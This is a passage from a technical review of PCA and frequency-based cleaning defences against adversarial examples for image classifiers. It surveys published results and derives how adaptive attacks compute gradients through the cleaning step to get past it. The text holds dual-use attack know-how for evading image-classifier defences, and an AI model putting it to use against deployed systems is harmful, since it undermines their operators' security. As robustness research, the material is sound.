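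Whitening multiplies such a component by a factor about $10^{15}$ times larger than it would use for a component that held all the variance. This probably explains why Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that every FGSM image on MNIST lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. An attacker can avoid the effect by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images, which seems to contradict Hendrycks and Gimpel's earlier detection scores of 92.8% and 100%. The size of the attacks may partly explain the disagreement. An FGSM step of 10/255 changes a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 2.2, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average of 0.169, about a thirteenth as much, against the one CIFAR-10 network for which they give a figure. Hendrycks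 and Gimpel also kept only images that the network assigned to the target class with more than 50% probability, and their whitening would bring out small excesses that an average of raw coefficients could miss. Neither paper tests these explanations.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to evade their own detector by adding a penalty to the attack to keep the late coefficients within the normal range. The attack then failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner later made adversarial examples that changed only the first $k$ components and passed the detector. The earlier search had therefore missed examples that existed, and its failure does not show that adversarial images must change the late components.

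These papers use conflicting terms for the components with less variance. Carlini and Wagner write that adversarial examples put more weight on "the larger principal components", meaning those with larger numbers in the list, which have less variance. A reader who takes "larger" to mean "with more variance" will understand the opposite of what they found. Hendrycks and Gimpel call the same components "lower-ranked", *Efficient detection of adversarial images* calls them "least significant", and Jere and colleagues call them "smaller".

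The single-image method of Jere and colleagues gives weaker evidence than its detection accuracy suggests. They attacked three ImageNet networks with three methods, and a detector trained on one combination of attack and network detected adversarial images from the other combinations with an average accuracy of 93.36%. But the detector uses the network's confidence as well as the number of components. Some of these attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where the network is unsure, so confidence alone may account for part of the result. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that when an attack stops at around 50% probability, this low confidence often makes the adversarial images easy to tell from clean ones.

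### The frequencies that perturbations use

The late components of photographs are roughly high-frequency waves, so the frequency content of a perturbation gives indirect evidence about which components it lies in. This evidence is most useful for large images, for which full PCA is impractical. The usual tools for measuring frequency content are the Fourier transform and the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which both split an image into waves.

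Noise can be "mostly high-frequency" without favouring high frequencies, because most of the waves in a two-dimensional image have high frequencies. The lower half of the frequencies in each direction accounts for only a quarter of the waves, so noise spread evenly across all the waves has three quarters of its energy outside that quarter.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran PGD on every test image, took the Fourier transform of each successful perturbation and averaged the results. Against a network with ordinary training, the perturbations were spread uniformly over the frequencies, as random noise is, and so had more high-frequency content than photographs. If the same held for principal components, the $k/d$ rule would apply, and cleaning would remove the same share of the perturbation as of random noise. Against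 an adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted to low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images. Cleaning would let most of each perturbation through.

Yin and colleagues also tested sensitivity directly by adding one wave at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Each wave had an L2 size of 4, more than twice the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows, so the result describes fairly large perturbations. An ImageNet network showed the same pattern. Yin and colleagues concluded from these results that an attacker could easily find errors by searching the low frequencies, and that defences based on removing high frequencies should not be expected to withstand a worst-case attack.

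*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) reports that which frequencies of an adversarial perturbation most affect a network's output depends on the dataset. Averaged over the validation images, these were high frequencies for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but low to middle frequencies for Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, even without adversarial training. The pattern was the same with a different architecture and with L2 instead of L∞ attacks. Maiya and colleagues call the idea that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise a common misconception. They think it took hold because blurring and JPEG compression did well in early experiments, most of them on CIFAR-10.

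They then restricted the attack to one frequency at a time. High-frequency attacks did more damage to ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, while low-frequency attacks did more damage to adversarially trained ones. On the two ImageNet datasets, adversarial training reduced the damage across the frequency spectrum but did not reverse the trend.

*Low-frequency attacks.* A direct way to test the claim about the discarded components is to forbid the attacker to use high frequencies. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, did this with the Carlini-Wagner attack on 224 × 224 colour photographs. They allowed only the lowest fraction of the frequencies in each direction:

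| Frequencies allowed in each direction | Dimensions available | Success rate | Mean squared change, relative to the unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1 |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.5 |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 5.8 |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 5.6 |

The attack still succeeded on every image when it was restricted to frequencies that make up one sixty-fourth of the dimensions. The mean squared change was 2.5 times as large, so the perturbation was about 1.6 times as long. A cleaning step that kept exactly those frequencies would remove none of the perturbation. Guo and colleagues describe even the most restricted perturbations as imperceptible.

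They also tested random noise of equal L2 length on 1,000 ImageNet images. Of the settings they tried, noise drawn from the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction caused the most errors, and noise drawn from the whole space caused the fewest. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so this network's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are most sensitive where photographs vary least.

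Guo's experiment leaves open whether low frequencies are special or whether any small set of waves would work. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, compared attacks restricted to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, using 1,000 images of 299 × 299 pixels from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. The low, middle and random attacks used the same number of waves, for instance 18.3% of the total. The low-frequency attack always did best of the four, but against an undefended network, an attack that could use every frequency did better still. So low frequencies are enough to attack ImageNet networks, but an attacker has no reason to use only those if there is no cleaning step to get past.

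Sharma and colleagues found that the advantage of low frequencies did not carry over to CIFAR-10. They attribute this to its small images, since 32 × 32 pixels leave little room for a varied spectrum. But when Maiya and colleagues trained new networks on shrunken ImageNet images, they saw the same low-to-middle-frequency pattern as before. This suggests that the difference comes mainly from the content of the datasets.

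In these experiments, the intuition that changes to leading components would be visible seems to hold at large perturbation budgets but not at the smaller ones common on ImageNet. Sharma and colleagues found that at a budget of 16/255, low-frequency perturbations were perceptible and unrestricted ones were not. Maiya and colleagues, who used 4/255 for ImageNet, reported that people could not see low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets.

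In *MANI-Pure*, a cleaning defence based on a generative image model, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the perturbations from common attacks and found them concentrated in high frequencies, with clear differences between attacks. They also found that adversarial images differ from clean ones mainly at high frequencies. This second result is weaker evidence. It has the same problem as whitening, because photographs have so little high-frequency power that even an evenly spread perturbation stands out there. The paper also cites Yin and colleagues for the view that perturbations often concentrate in high frequencies, although Yin and colleagues' averages for an ordinary network were uniform.

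*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared the frequency spectra of 20-step PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ordinary ImageNet network relied strongly on middle frequencies, and it relied less on high frequencies than the ordinary CIFAR-10 network did. This agrees with what Maiya and colleagues found on an older type of network.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked vision-language models with PGD, projecting each step into a chosen frequency band. The low-frequency attack succeeded in 79% of cases and the high-frequency attack in 82%. A defence that completely removed one band would still leave the models open to attacks in the other, which succeed about as often.

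### Why the spectrum changes

A gradient attack changes the patterns the classifier responds to, which depend on the data. If fine texture predicts the label in the training set, an ordinary network learns to use it, and the attack then contains fine texture. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks were vulnerable to both low- and high-frequency perturbations, while Tiny ImageNet networks were much more vulnerable to low-frequency ones.

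Training also affects which frequencies adversarial perturbations contain. In the same paper, perturbations for a model that drew more information from low frequencies had more low-frequency content, on the same kind of data. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) took the Fourier transform of networks' input gradients and found that the frequencies the networks were sensitive to depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Adding a term to the training loss could also shift these frequencies.

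Adversarial training is the case that matters most to a defender, because the weaknesses that remain after it tend to lie at lower frequencies. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) lists several studies in which adversarially trained models became more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. Yin and colleagues suggest this happens because photographs have most of their power in low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones. Putting PCA cleaning in front of an adversarially trained network may therefore help little, since both defences act mainly on high frequencies.

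The attack method also affects the result. FGSM and L∞ PGD use only the sign of the gradient. This turns a smooth pattern into one that jumps abruptly between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, which adds high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues note that their L∞ attacks therefore contain some high-frequency content even when they restrict the gradient to low frequencies.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) shows that the attack method can also shift perturbations strongly towards low frequencies. Its attack adjusts a compressed code rather than the pixels themselves, and an image generator's decoder turns that code back into a picture. The decoder favours smooth structures, and the resulting perturbations are concentrated near zero frequency, with much less middle- and high-frequency content than those of ordinary pixel-based attacks.

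Yin and colleagues say that the statistics of adversarial perturbations are not a well-defined object of study because they depend on how the attacker makes the perturbations. A measured spectrum describes one attack on one network. It can help predict what cleaning will do to that attack, but it puts no limit on the spectra of other attacks.

### Whether the classifier can do without the discarded components

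The remaining premise concerns how much cleaning harms classification. Classifiers can use low-variance detail, as the CIFAR-10 network trained only on components 513 to 3,072 showed. Similarly, Yin and colleagues found that ImageNet networks trained and tested on severely high-pass-filtered pictures classified more than 50% correctly, although people can hardly see anything in those pictures until they are rescaled. *It Is All About Data* describes work that attributes adversarial examples to this difference in perception, in which people rely mostly on low frequencies while models use both low and high ones.

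Coarse and fine structure may carry much of the same information about the label, so a network that can classify images from fine detail alone may not need that detail. A better test is to train networks on smoothed images, which Yin and colleagues did by putting a low-pass filter in front of the network. On CIFAR-10 the filter kept 15 × 15 of the 32 × 32 frequencies, about 22%, and accuracy fell from 96.3% to 92.4%. On ImageNet it kept 45 × 45 frequencies, about 4% at the usual input size, and accuracy fell from 76.2% to 70.8%.

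Whether these losses count as small depends on the use. On CIFAR-10, a loss of four percentage points more than doubled the error rate, from 3.7% to 7.7%. An existing network that was not trained on smoothed images may lose more. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* accepts that perturbations lie mostly in the late components but keeps those components, on the grounds that they contain useful information. Its detector changes them randomly as part of a test of whether the image is suspiciously close to a decision boundary.

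Maiya and colleagues tested how much different frequencies matter for each dataset by removing some of them during training and testing on complete images. When they dropped 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Dropping nearly all of the highest quarter had little or no effect on accuracy for Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, but it did affect accuracy for CIFAR-10.

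ImageNet networks rely least on the detail that cleaning discards, and perturbations on ImageNet mostly use low and middle frequencies, which cleaning tends to keep. On CIFAR-10, more of the perturbation lies in the high frequencies, but the classifier also uses them more. This is expected if attacks target the features that a classifier has learned. If cleaning reduces accuracy only slightly on a dataset, it is therefore also likely to remove less of the attack's effect there.

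## Results when the attacker ignores the cleaning step

Much of PCA cleaning's reputation comes from experiments in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a classifier without the cleaning step. Most date from 2017 to 2022 and use the networks and attacks of those years. Some report large gains, but these may not come from removing the perturbation. In one comparison, adding random noise to the image worked as well as compressing it.

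### A linear classifier on MNIST

Bhagoji and colleagues trained one linear support vector machine on ordinary MNIST digits and others on digits projected onto the first $k$ components. They computed the shortest L2 route across the ordinary classifier's decision boundary, moved each digit along it, and gave the result to the classifiers trained on projected digits. Attack success is the share of correctly classified digits that the perturbation turns into errors. At an L2 budget of 1.0, which would change each pixel by about 0.036 if spread evenly, they found:

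| Components kept | Attack success | Accuracy on unattacked digits |
|---|---|---|
| All 784, no defence | 100% | 91.5% |
| 331 | 56.7% | 91.4% |
| 100 | 5.9% | 90.9% |
| 80 | 3.4% | 90.6% |

Keeping even fewer components made little further difference: attack success was 4.4% with 30 components and 1.4% with 10.

The row for 331 components matches the usual description of the defence, since it retains 99% of the variance. With that many components, more than half of the attacks still succeeded. The defence stopped nearly all of them only at 100 components or fewer, which retain less than 95% of the variance. So this experiment doesn't support the idea that a defender can stop nearly all of the attacks while keeping nearly all of the variance.

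The results show that the defender could discard more components. Dropping components 101 to 331 lowered the classifier's accuracy by about half a percentage point and cut attack success by 51 points. The attack relied heavily on those components and the classifier could manage without them, but a 99% variance threshold keeps them all. Variance retained doesn't reflect how strongly the classifier weights each component, which this attacker exploits.

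The gain at 80 components is too large to be explained by perturbations that only just fool the undefended classifier. Without the defence, a perturbation of length 0.16 is enough to make the classifier wrong on half of the test set, so a budget of 1.0 goes far past the boundary for most digits. Bhagoji and colleagues also found that the unaware attacker needed 25 times as large a budget to cause 60% misclassification with the defence as without it.

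The defence in this setting has been described as a kind of noise removal. That may be right, but the defended classifier also has new weights, and a perturbation designed for the old weights could be less effective for that reason alone. Testing the classifier with its old weights on projected digits would have isolated the effect of noise removal. When the attacker knew about the projection, the defence still helped, but much less.

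For neural networks, the unaware attacker was weaker even without the defence. Bhagoji and colleagues took a single gradient step of L2 length 1.5 on a network with two hidden layers and transferred the result to a larger network with three. The attack succeeded 51.2% of the time without the defence and 13.2% of the time when PCA kept 40 components. The second figure is low partly because the larger network resisted transferred attacks, and a multi-step attack might have done better. The defence helped a convolutional network only marginally, probably because PCA removes local detail that the convolutional layers use. This exception matters because most image classifiers of the time were convolutional.

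Clean accuracy fell only slightly in all of these MNIST tests, where every classifier was trained on projected digits. At 40 components, the network with two hidden layers went from 97.5% to 96.7%, and the support vector machine from 91.5% to 89.0%. The paper's summary table lists a loss of 0.22% for the support vector machine at 80 components, but its detailed accuracy figures give 0.88 percentage points, and 0.22 is the neural network's loss.

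### Cleaning in front of an unchanged network

Shaham and colleagues put single-image PCA in front of Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, two convolutional networks for photographs, and left the weights as they were. They used 1,000 images from the 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. Cleaning the unattacked images reduced accuracy considerably:

| Cleaning step | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 |
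|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| PCA on rows, 36 components | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| PCA on patches, 13 components | 73.0% | 81.1% |
| Low-pass filter | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| JPEG compression | 88.3% | 91.2% |
| Wavelet approximation | 90.1% | 93.3% |
| Wavelet soft-thresholding | 91.1% | 94.1% |

Wavelets are short, localised waves. The approximation keeps only the coarse ones, and soft-thresholding shrinks all their strengths towards zero, so the weakest disappear.

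On unattacked images, PCA on rows raised Inception-v3's error rate from 4.4% to 20.4%, and PCA on patches raised it to 27%. These figures also indicate the best result to expect under attack, because even if cleaning removed a perturbation completely, the network would still make the errors it makes on cleaned, unattacked images.

Shaham and colleagues then attacked Inception-v3 with FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, cleaned the attacked images and returned them to the same network. JPEG mostly did at least as well as every other method across all three attacks and all perturbation sizes. PCA on patches did better than JPEG only against large FGSM perturbations. If anything, this comparison should have favoured PCA, because the number of components was chosen for this test, as were the settings of the other methods.

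Neither form of PCA did well against any of the attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4. Perturbations with an L2 norm below about 8% of the image's seldom fooled Inception-v4 even without cleaning. Cleaning can therefore correct few errors on these images, and it still reduces accuracy.

An unretrained network suffers because, for an unattacked image, the cleaning is itself a perturbation. The network receives $x - r$, where

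$$r = (I - P)(x - \mu)$$

is the detail in the discarded components and $I$ is the identity matrix. Nobody has aimed $r$ at the network's weaknesses, but it can be larger than a typical attack. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, rebuilt ImageNet pictures from 22 principal components and reported how closely they matched the originals. For one network the match was 27.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 11/255 per pixel value, more than the usual attack budget of 8/255.

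A trained network's early layers respond to edges and fine texture, and its later layers are tuned to the proportions those responses had in training. Cleaning changes these proportions because it weakens some responses and leaves others intact. It can also add faint streaks that photographs don't contain, because every row of a cleaned picture is a mixture of the same 36 row patterns. A network can adjust to these changes only if it is trained on cleaned images.

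The newer networks that Evans and colleagues tested have the same problem. None of them had any fine-tuning:

| Network | No compression | JPEG | PCA, 22 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.3% | 54.7% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 66.3% | 54.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.0% | 70.7% | 67.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.8% | 68.7% | 67.3% |

With PCA, the two ResNets, which are convolutional, each lost about 26 percentage points of accuracy. The two vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate, lost about 12. JPEG again reduced accuracy less than PCA, though it also changed the pictures less. The ImageNet network that Yin and colleagues trained on low-pass-filtered images lost about 5 points. The filters and networks differ too much for an exact comparison, but training on filtered images probably accounts for much of the gap.

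### Removing components until the answer changes

Jere and colleagues' single-image detector removes components, starting with those of least variance, until the network's output label changes, and uses that point to classify the image as adversarial or clean.

For each combination of network and attack, Jere and colleagues collected 128 ordinary images and 100 adversarial ones. Detectors trained and tested on the same combination averaged 94.81% accuracy, compared with 56% for labelling every image ordinary. The attacker had full access to the network but did not try to deceive the detector.

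The choice of attacks matters more than that score. The three attacks were Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and a method that changes one pixel at a time and tries to change as few as possible. All three look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. *DeepFool* (2015) defines an adversarial perturbation as the minimal one that changes the label, and shows an example in which its perturbation is smaller than FGSM's.

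Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, repeated the experiment with more attacks and called the earlier results "highly optimistic". They used 500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-18. They also turned the detector into a defence. When it flags an image, the system outputs the label that the network switches to when its answer first changes. In their results below, "runner-up" is a simpler rule that picks the class with the second-highest score on the full image. Both recovery columns cover all adversarial images, flagged or not.

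| Attack | Setting | Detector accuracy | Right label recovered | Right label by runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | – | 99.0% | 100% | 96.4% |
| DeepFool | 0.01 | 83.5% | 46.8% | 8.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.1 | 84.5% | 41.9% | 6.6% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 79.5% | 55.5% | 10.2% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 58.5% | 37.6% | 0.6% |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 69.5% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 64.0% | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| FGSM | 0.5 | 81.0% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

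The method recovered the right label for every Carlini-Wagner image but for only 1.6% to 28.1% of the FGSM images, although FGSM is the crudest attack in the table. The result at the largest FGSM setting is weak evidence against the method, because a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any picture uniformly grey. But the method also failed on more than 70% of the images at a change of 0.03 per pixel, which is close to the common limit of 8/255.

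The method's perfect score doesn't fully carry over to other networks either. On VGG-11, an older convolutional network, it recovered 83.4% of the Carlini-Wagner images, while the runner-up rule recovered 71.6%.

If the detector wrongly flags an ordinary image that the network had classified correctly, the system replaces the right label with a wrong one, because the procedure always returns a different label from the original. The detector is right only 60% to 85% of the time for most attacks in the table, so this could happen often.

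### Why a minimal perturbation is easy to undo

The runner-up column explains most of the Carlini-Wagner result. The attack searches for the smallest change that works, so it stops as soon as the wrong class scores slightly higher than the right one. The right class is then usually second, and almost any disturbance can put it back in first place. Gupte and colleagues suspect the same cause. Their plots of the scores for individual images show that the Carlini-Wagner attack mainly swapped the top two classes, while FGSM changed many scores.

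A small calculation shows how little the cleaning has to do. Suppose the right class leads by 10 points, and the attack moves the balance by 10.1. The wrong class wins by 0.1. If cleaning cancels just 1% of the attack's effect, the balance has moved by only 9.999 and the right class wins again. An attack that had moved the balance by 20 would survive the loss of almost half its effect. (This ignores the effect of cleaning on the picture itself, which can push the scores either way.)

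DeepFool doesn't fit this explanation well. It also aims for the smallest perturbation, yet the correct class ranked second for fewer than one in ten of its images. If the attack had stopped just across the decision boundary, the correct class should have ranked second much more often, so these perturbations probably went well past the boundary. An attack's name is therefore a poor guide to how fragile its results are. Fragility depends on the attack's settings, which Gupte and colleagues point out were not reported for the original experiment.

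Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether the kind of disturbance applied to an attacked image affects how much accuracy is recovered. They tuned PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack to stay as close as possible to the original images, and these attacks reduced the accuracy of undefended networks to 0%. They then disturbed the attacked images with SVD compression (which is closely related to single-image PCA), frequency-based compression, coarser colours, or added uniform or Gaussian noise. At its best setting, each method restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.6% and 76.1% for the same networks on clean images.

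The recovery depended on how far the defence moved the image and hardly at all on how it did so. The usual account, that PCA cleaning works by removing the perturbation, does not easily explain this, because Gaussian noise removes nothing. A high recovery rate against a minimal attack is therefore no evidence that the perturbation lay in the discarded components. Dziedzic and Krishnan also found that the network's output is unusually sensitive around adversarial examples close to the original image, which would explain why a small random change so often restores the label.

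Adversarial images are no longer fragile once the attacker pushes them further past the decision boundary. The defender must then disturb the image more to overcome the larger perturbation, and at some point that disturbance itself causes misclassification. Dziedzic and Krishnan report that such attacks can defeat all of these defences while remaining imperceptible, even if the attacker doesn't know which defence is in place. In a related test on CIFAR-10, an attacker who guessed that the defence added random noise reduced accuracy from 93.1% to 24.6%, although the defence was actually SVD compression.

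With the support vector machine on MNIST, by contrast, the defence stopped nearly all the perturbations even though they went far past the decision boundary. Fragility can't explain this result, so the cause must be the perturbations' direction or the retraining. The evidence for this explanation is good for a linear classifier on centred digits but much weaker for convolutional networks on photographs.

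### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on PCA adds little evidence about attackers who are unaware of the cleaning step. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* compares ordinary and sparse PCA on MNIST and on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes and frogs). Its gradient attacks run through the whole model, including the projection, so the attacker knew about the cleaning step, as in the 2022 experiments of Al-Najjar and Megyeri. Another attack only queries the model for its output probabilities, but these already reflect the projection.

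Evans and colleagues also use PCA in their attacks, but their attacker perturbs the image after compression, so no cleaning step acts on the perturbation. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, they applied JPEG compression after an FGSM attack, which raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 23.4% to 45.9%. They did not run that experiment with PCA.

Papers still cite PCA as a defence, although the evidence no longer supports it. Jere and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper as showing that PCA is effective against certain attacks on small datasets, but that paper is best known for showing how to evade the detectors it examined, including those based on PCA. In November 2026, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* still listed PCA among the defences that remove perturbations. It credits the idea partly to Hendrycks, but his method with Gimpel used PCA to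 detect adversarial images, not to clean them.

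## How an attack is computed through the cleaning step

PCA cleaning passes everything in the retained subspace to the classifier, so an attacker who knows about the cleaning can put the whole perturbation there. If $\delta$ is a combination of the $k$ components kept, then $P\delta = \delta$, and the classifier receives $\hat{x} + \delta$, the cleaned image with the full perturbation on top. Cleaning it again changes nothing. The components have length 1 and stand at right angles, so $U_k^\top U_k$ is the identity matrix and

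$$P^2 = U_k (U_k^\top U_k) U_k^\top = U_k U_k^\top = P.$$

The cleaning can still make the attack harder, because it leaves only $k$ useful directions instead of $d$, and the classifier may be less sensitive along them. Under an L2 budget, the attacker never gains by leaving the retained subspace. If some $\delta$ fools the defended system, then $P\delta$ does too, since both produce the same cleaned image, and $P\delta$ is never longer than $\delta$. The shortest successful perturbation is therefore the shortest one within the retained subspace that moves $\hat{x}$ to a point the classifier gets wrong.

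Bhagoji and colleagues describe their defence in similar terms. They want the nearest adversarial example to be farther from the original image, not harder to compute. An attack that succeeds with a larger perturbation therefore doesn't contradict their claim.

### The gradient of the defended system

Let $L(v)$ be the classifier's loss on the image $v$ that it receives. The attacker controls $x$, not $\hat{x}$, and needs to know how the loss changes with $x$. The chain rule gives

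$$\nabla_x L(\hat{x}) = P^\top \nabla L(\hat{x}) = P\,\nabla L(\hat{x}),$$

where the last step uses the symmetry of $P$. The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's ordinary gradient at the cleaned image and projects that gradient onto the retained components. If the classifier takes the $k$ coefficients instead of a rebuilt image, the attacker multiplies its gradient by $U_k$ to turn $k$ numbers back into $d$. Bhagoji and colleagues derive the general rule for any linear transformation $B$, in which $B^\top$ takes the place of $P$.

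Bhagoji and colleagues add the projection matrix to the network as a linear layer after the input, so the software that computes gradients for training also computes them through the projection automatically. FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack then run on the combined network without approximation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that when a cleaning step is smooth and differentiable, computing gradients through the whole system is often enough to get past the defence.

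The gradient is zero along every discarded component because changes along those components don't affect the output. These zeros therefore don't hide adversarial examples from an attacker.

### A worked example

A linear classifier shows how much the cleaning can gain. Suppose the images have only three principal components, with variances 100, 4 and 0.04, and a mean of zero. The defender keeps the first two, which hold 104/104.04, or 99.96%, of the variance. The classifier computes the score

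$$0.1z_1 + 0.5z_2 + 5z_3$$

and makes an error when it falls below zero. The image is $(10, 2, 0.1)$, so its score is $1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5$.

The unaware attack takes the shortest path to a score of zero, which is to move directly against the weights $w = (0.1, 0.5, 5)$, whose length is 5.03. The distance is $2.5/5.03 = 0.50$, and the perturbation is about $(-0.01, -0.05, -0.49)$, almost all of it along the third component. Cleaning sets that component to zero, leaving $(9.99, 1.95, 0)$ with a score of 1.97. The cleaned image would have scored 2.00 without the attack, so the perturbation lowers the score by only 0.03.

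An adaptive attacker, who knows about the cleaning, starts from the cleaned image's score of 2.00 and uses only the retained weights, $Pw = (0.1, 0.5, 0)$, whose length is 0.51. The distance to the decision boundary is then $2.00/0.51 = 3.92$, and the perturbation is about $(-0.77, -3.85, 0)$. The cleaning leaves this perturbation unchanged, so it brings the score to zero, and any further step in the same direction causes an error. The attack succeeds, but its perturbation is nearly eight times as long as the one needed against the undefended classifier.

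That is a substantial gain, but it depends on the classifier's weights. Take the same data, the same cleaning step and a classifier with two of its weights exchanged:

$$0.1z_1 + 5z_2 + 0.5z_3.$$

For the image $(10, 0.3, 0.1)$ the score is 2.55 before cleaning and 2.50 after it.

| Score | Variance retained | L2 size needed, no cleaning | Score after cleaning, unaware attack | L2 size needed, with cleaning |
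|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1z_1 + 0.5z_2 + 5z_3$ | 99.96% | 0.50 | 1.97 | 3.92 |
| $0.1z_1 + 5z_2 + 0.5z_3$ | 99.96% | 0.51 | −0.02 | 0.50 |

Cleaning does not protect the second classifier. It removes a component that helped keep the score positive, so the attacker needs a slightly smaller perturbation than without cleaning. Even the attack computed without accounting for the cleaning step succeeds, because nearly all of its perturbation lies along the second component, which the defender keeps.

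The gain from cleaning thus depends on where the classifier is sensitive, which the variance retained doesn't measure. For a linear classifier, the required size grows by a factor of

$$\frac{m_{\text{after}}}{m_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\|w\|_2}{\|Pw\|_2},$$

where $m$ is the score before and after cleaning. The first classifier's weights follow the $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ trend that Bhagoji and colleagues describe. The second classifier relies mainly on a component with plenty of variance, as their support vector machine did with the first component on MNIST.

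The example keeps the classifier's weights unchanged. Retraining on cleaned images would change the retained weights, which could make the adaptive attack larger or smaller. A neural network has no single fixed weight for each pixel, so the attacker uses an iterative attack such as PGD.

### L∞ budgets and pixel limits

Under an L∞ budget, the best perturbation usually lies partly outside the retained subspace. Let $g = \nabla L(\hat{x})$. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by about $(Pg)^\top\delta$, which is largest for the FGSM step $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(Pg)$. Cleaning removes the part of this step that lies in the discarded components, but including that part doesn't weaken the attack, because the budget limits the change to each pixel rather than the total length of the perturbation.

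Suppose an image has three pixels, the single retained component is $(2, 1, 1)/\sqrt{6}$, and the score is the value of the first pixel. Without cleaning, an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can lower the score by exactly $\epsilon$. After cleaning, the first pixel is a blend of all three:

$$\hat{x}_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_3,$$

leaving out the constant from the mean. Lowering all three pixels by $\epsilon$ now lowers the score by $\tfrac{4}{3}\epsilon$, so this classifier has become a third more vulnerable. An attacker who insisted on staying in the retained subspace could only use $(-\epsilon, -\epsilon/2, -\epsilon/2)$, which lowers the score by $\epsilon$. Under an L2 budget, by contrast, the same cleaning step reduces the greatest possible effect from $\epsilon$ to about $0.82\epsilon$.

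This happens because a projection can never increase a weight vector's L2 length but can increase the sum of its absolute values, which determines the effect of an L∞ attack on a linear classifier. The change that reaches the classifier can also exceed the budget at a single pixel, because the budget applies only to the image the attacker submits. In the example, the change at the first pixel is $\tfrac{4}{3}\epsilon$ after cleaning.

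*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* turns this into a guarantee for a linear classifier on PCA coefficients. If $u$ holds the classifier's weights and the rows of $W$ are the components, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer if the score exceeds $\epsilon\|W^\top u\|_2$ for L2 or $\epsilon\|W^\top u\|_1$ for L∞, where the subscript 1 means the sum of absolute values. The paper uses these formulas to argue for sparse components, which involve fewer pixels and so tend to make the L∞ term smaller. It also predicts an L2 benefit, but its bound doesn't support that, because the bound depends on how much $W$ can stretch a vector. This factor is exactly 1 for ordinary components and at least 1 for any other set of unit-length components.

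Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which complicates the attack a little because a combination of principal components usually changes pixels all over the frame, including ones already at a limit. On MNIST, for example, the black background can't become any darker. If an attacker computes a perturbation in the retained subspace and then clips the image to this range, part of the clipped perturbation falls outside the subspace, and the cleaning removes that part.

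PGD computes each new gradient from the clipped image as the classifier receives it, so later steps make up for some of what clipping loses. The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids clipping through its change of variable. An attack that projects once, clips once and stops may be much weaker, and a defence tested only against it would look stronger than it is.

### The filtered gradient attack

Shaham and colleagues propose an attack that also uses the retained components but takes a different gradient. They write the image in terms of a complete set of basis patterns, which can be principal components, waves or wavelets:

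$$x = D_r z_r + D_f z_f.$$

The columns of $D_r$ are the patterns that the defence retains and those of $D_f$ are the ones it filters out, and $z_r$ and $z_f$ are their coefficients. The attacker changes only $z_r$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to those coefficients is

$$\nabla_{z_r} L(x) = D_r^\top \nabla L(x),$$

and multiplying by $D_r$ turns it back into an image:

$$D_r D_r^\top \nabla L(x) = P\,\nabla L(x).$$

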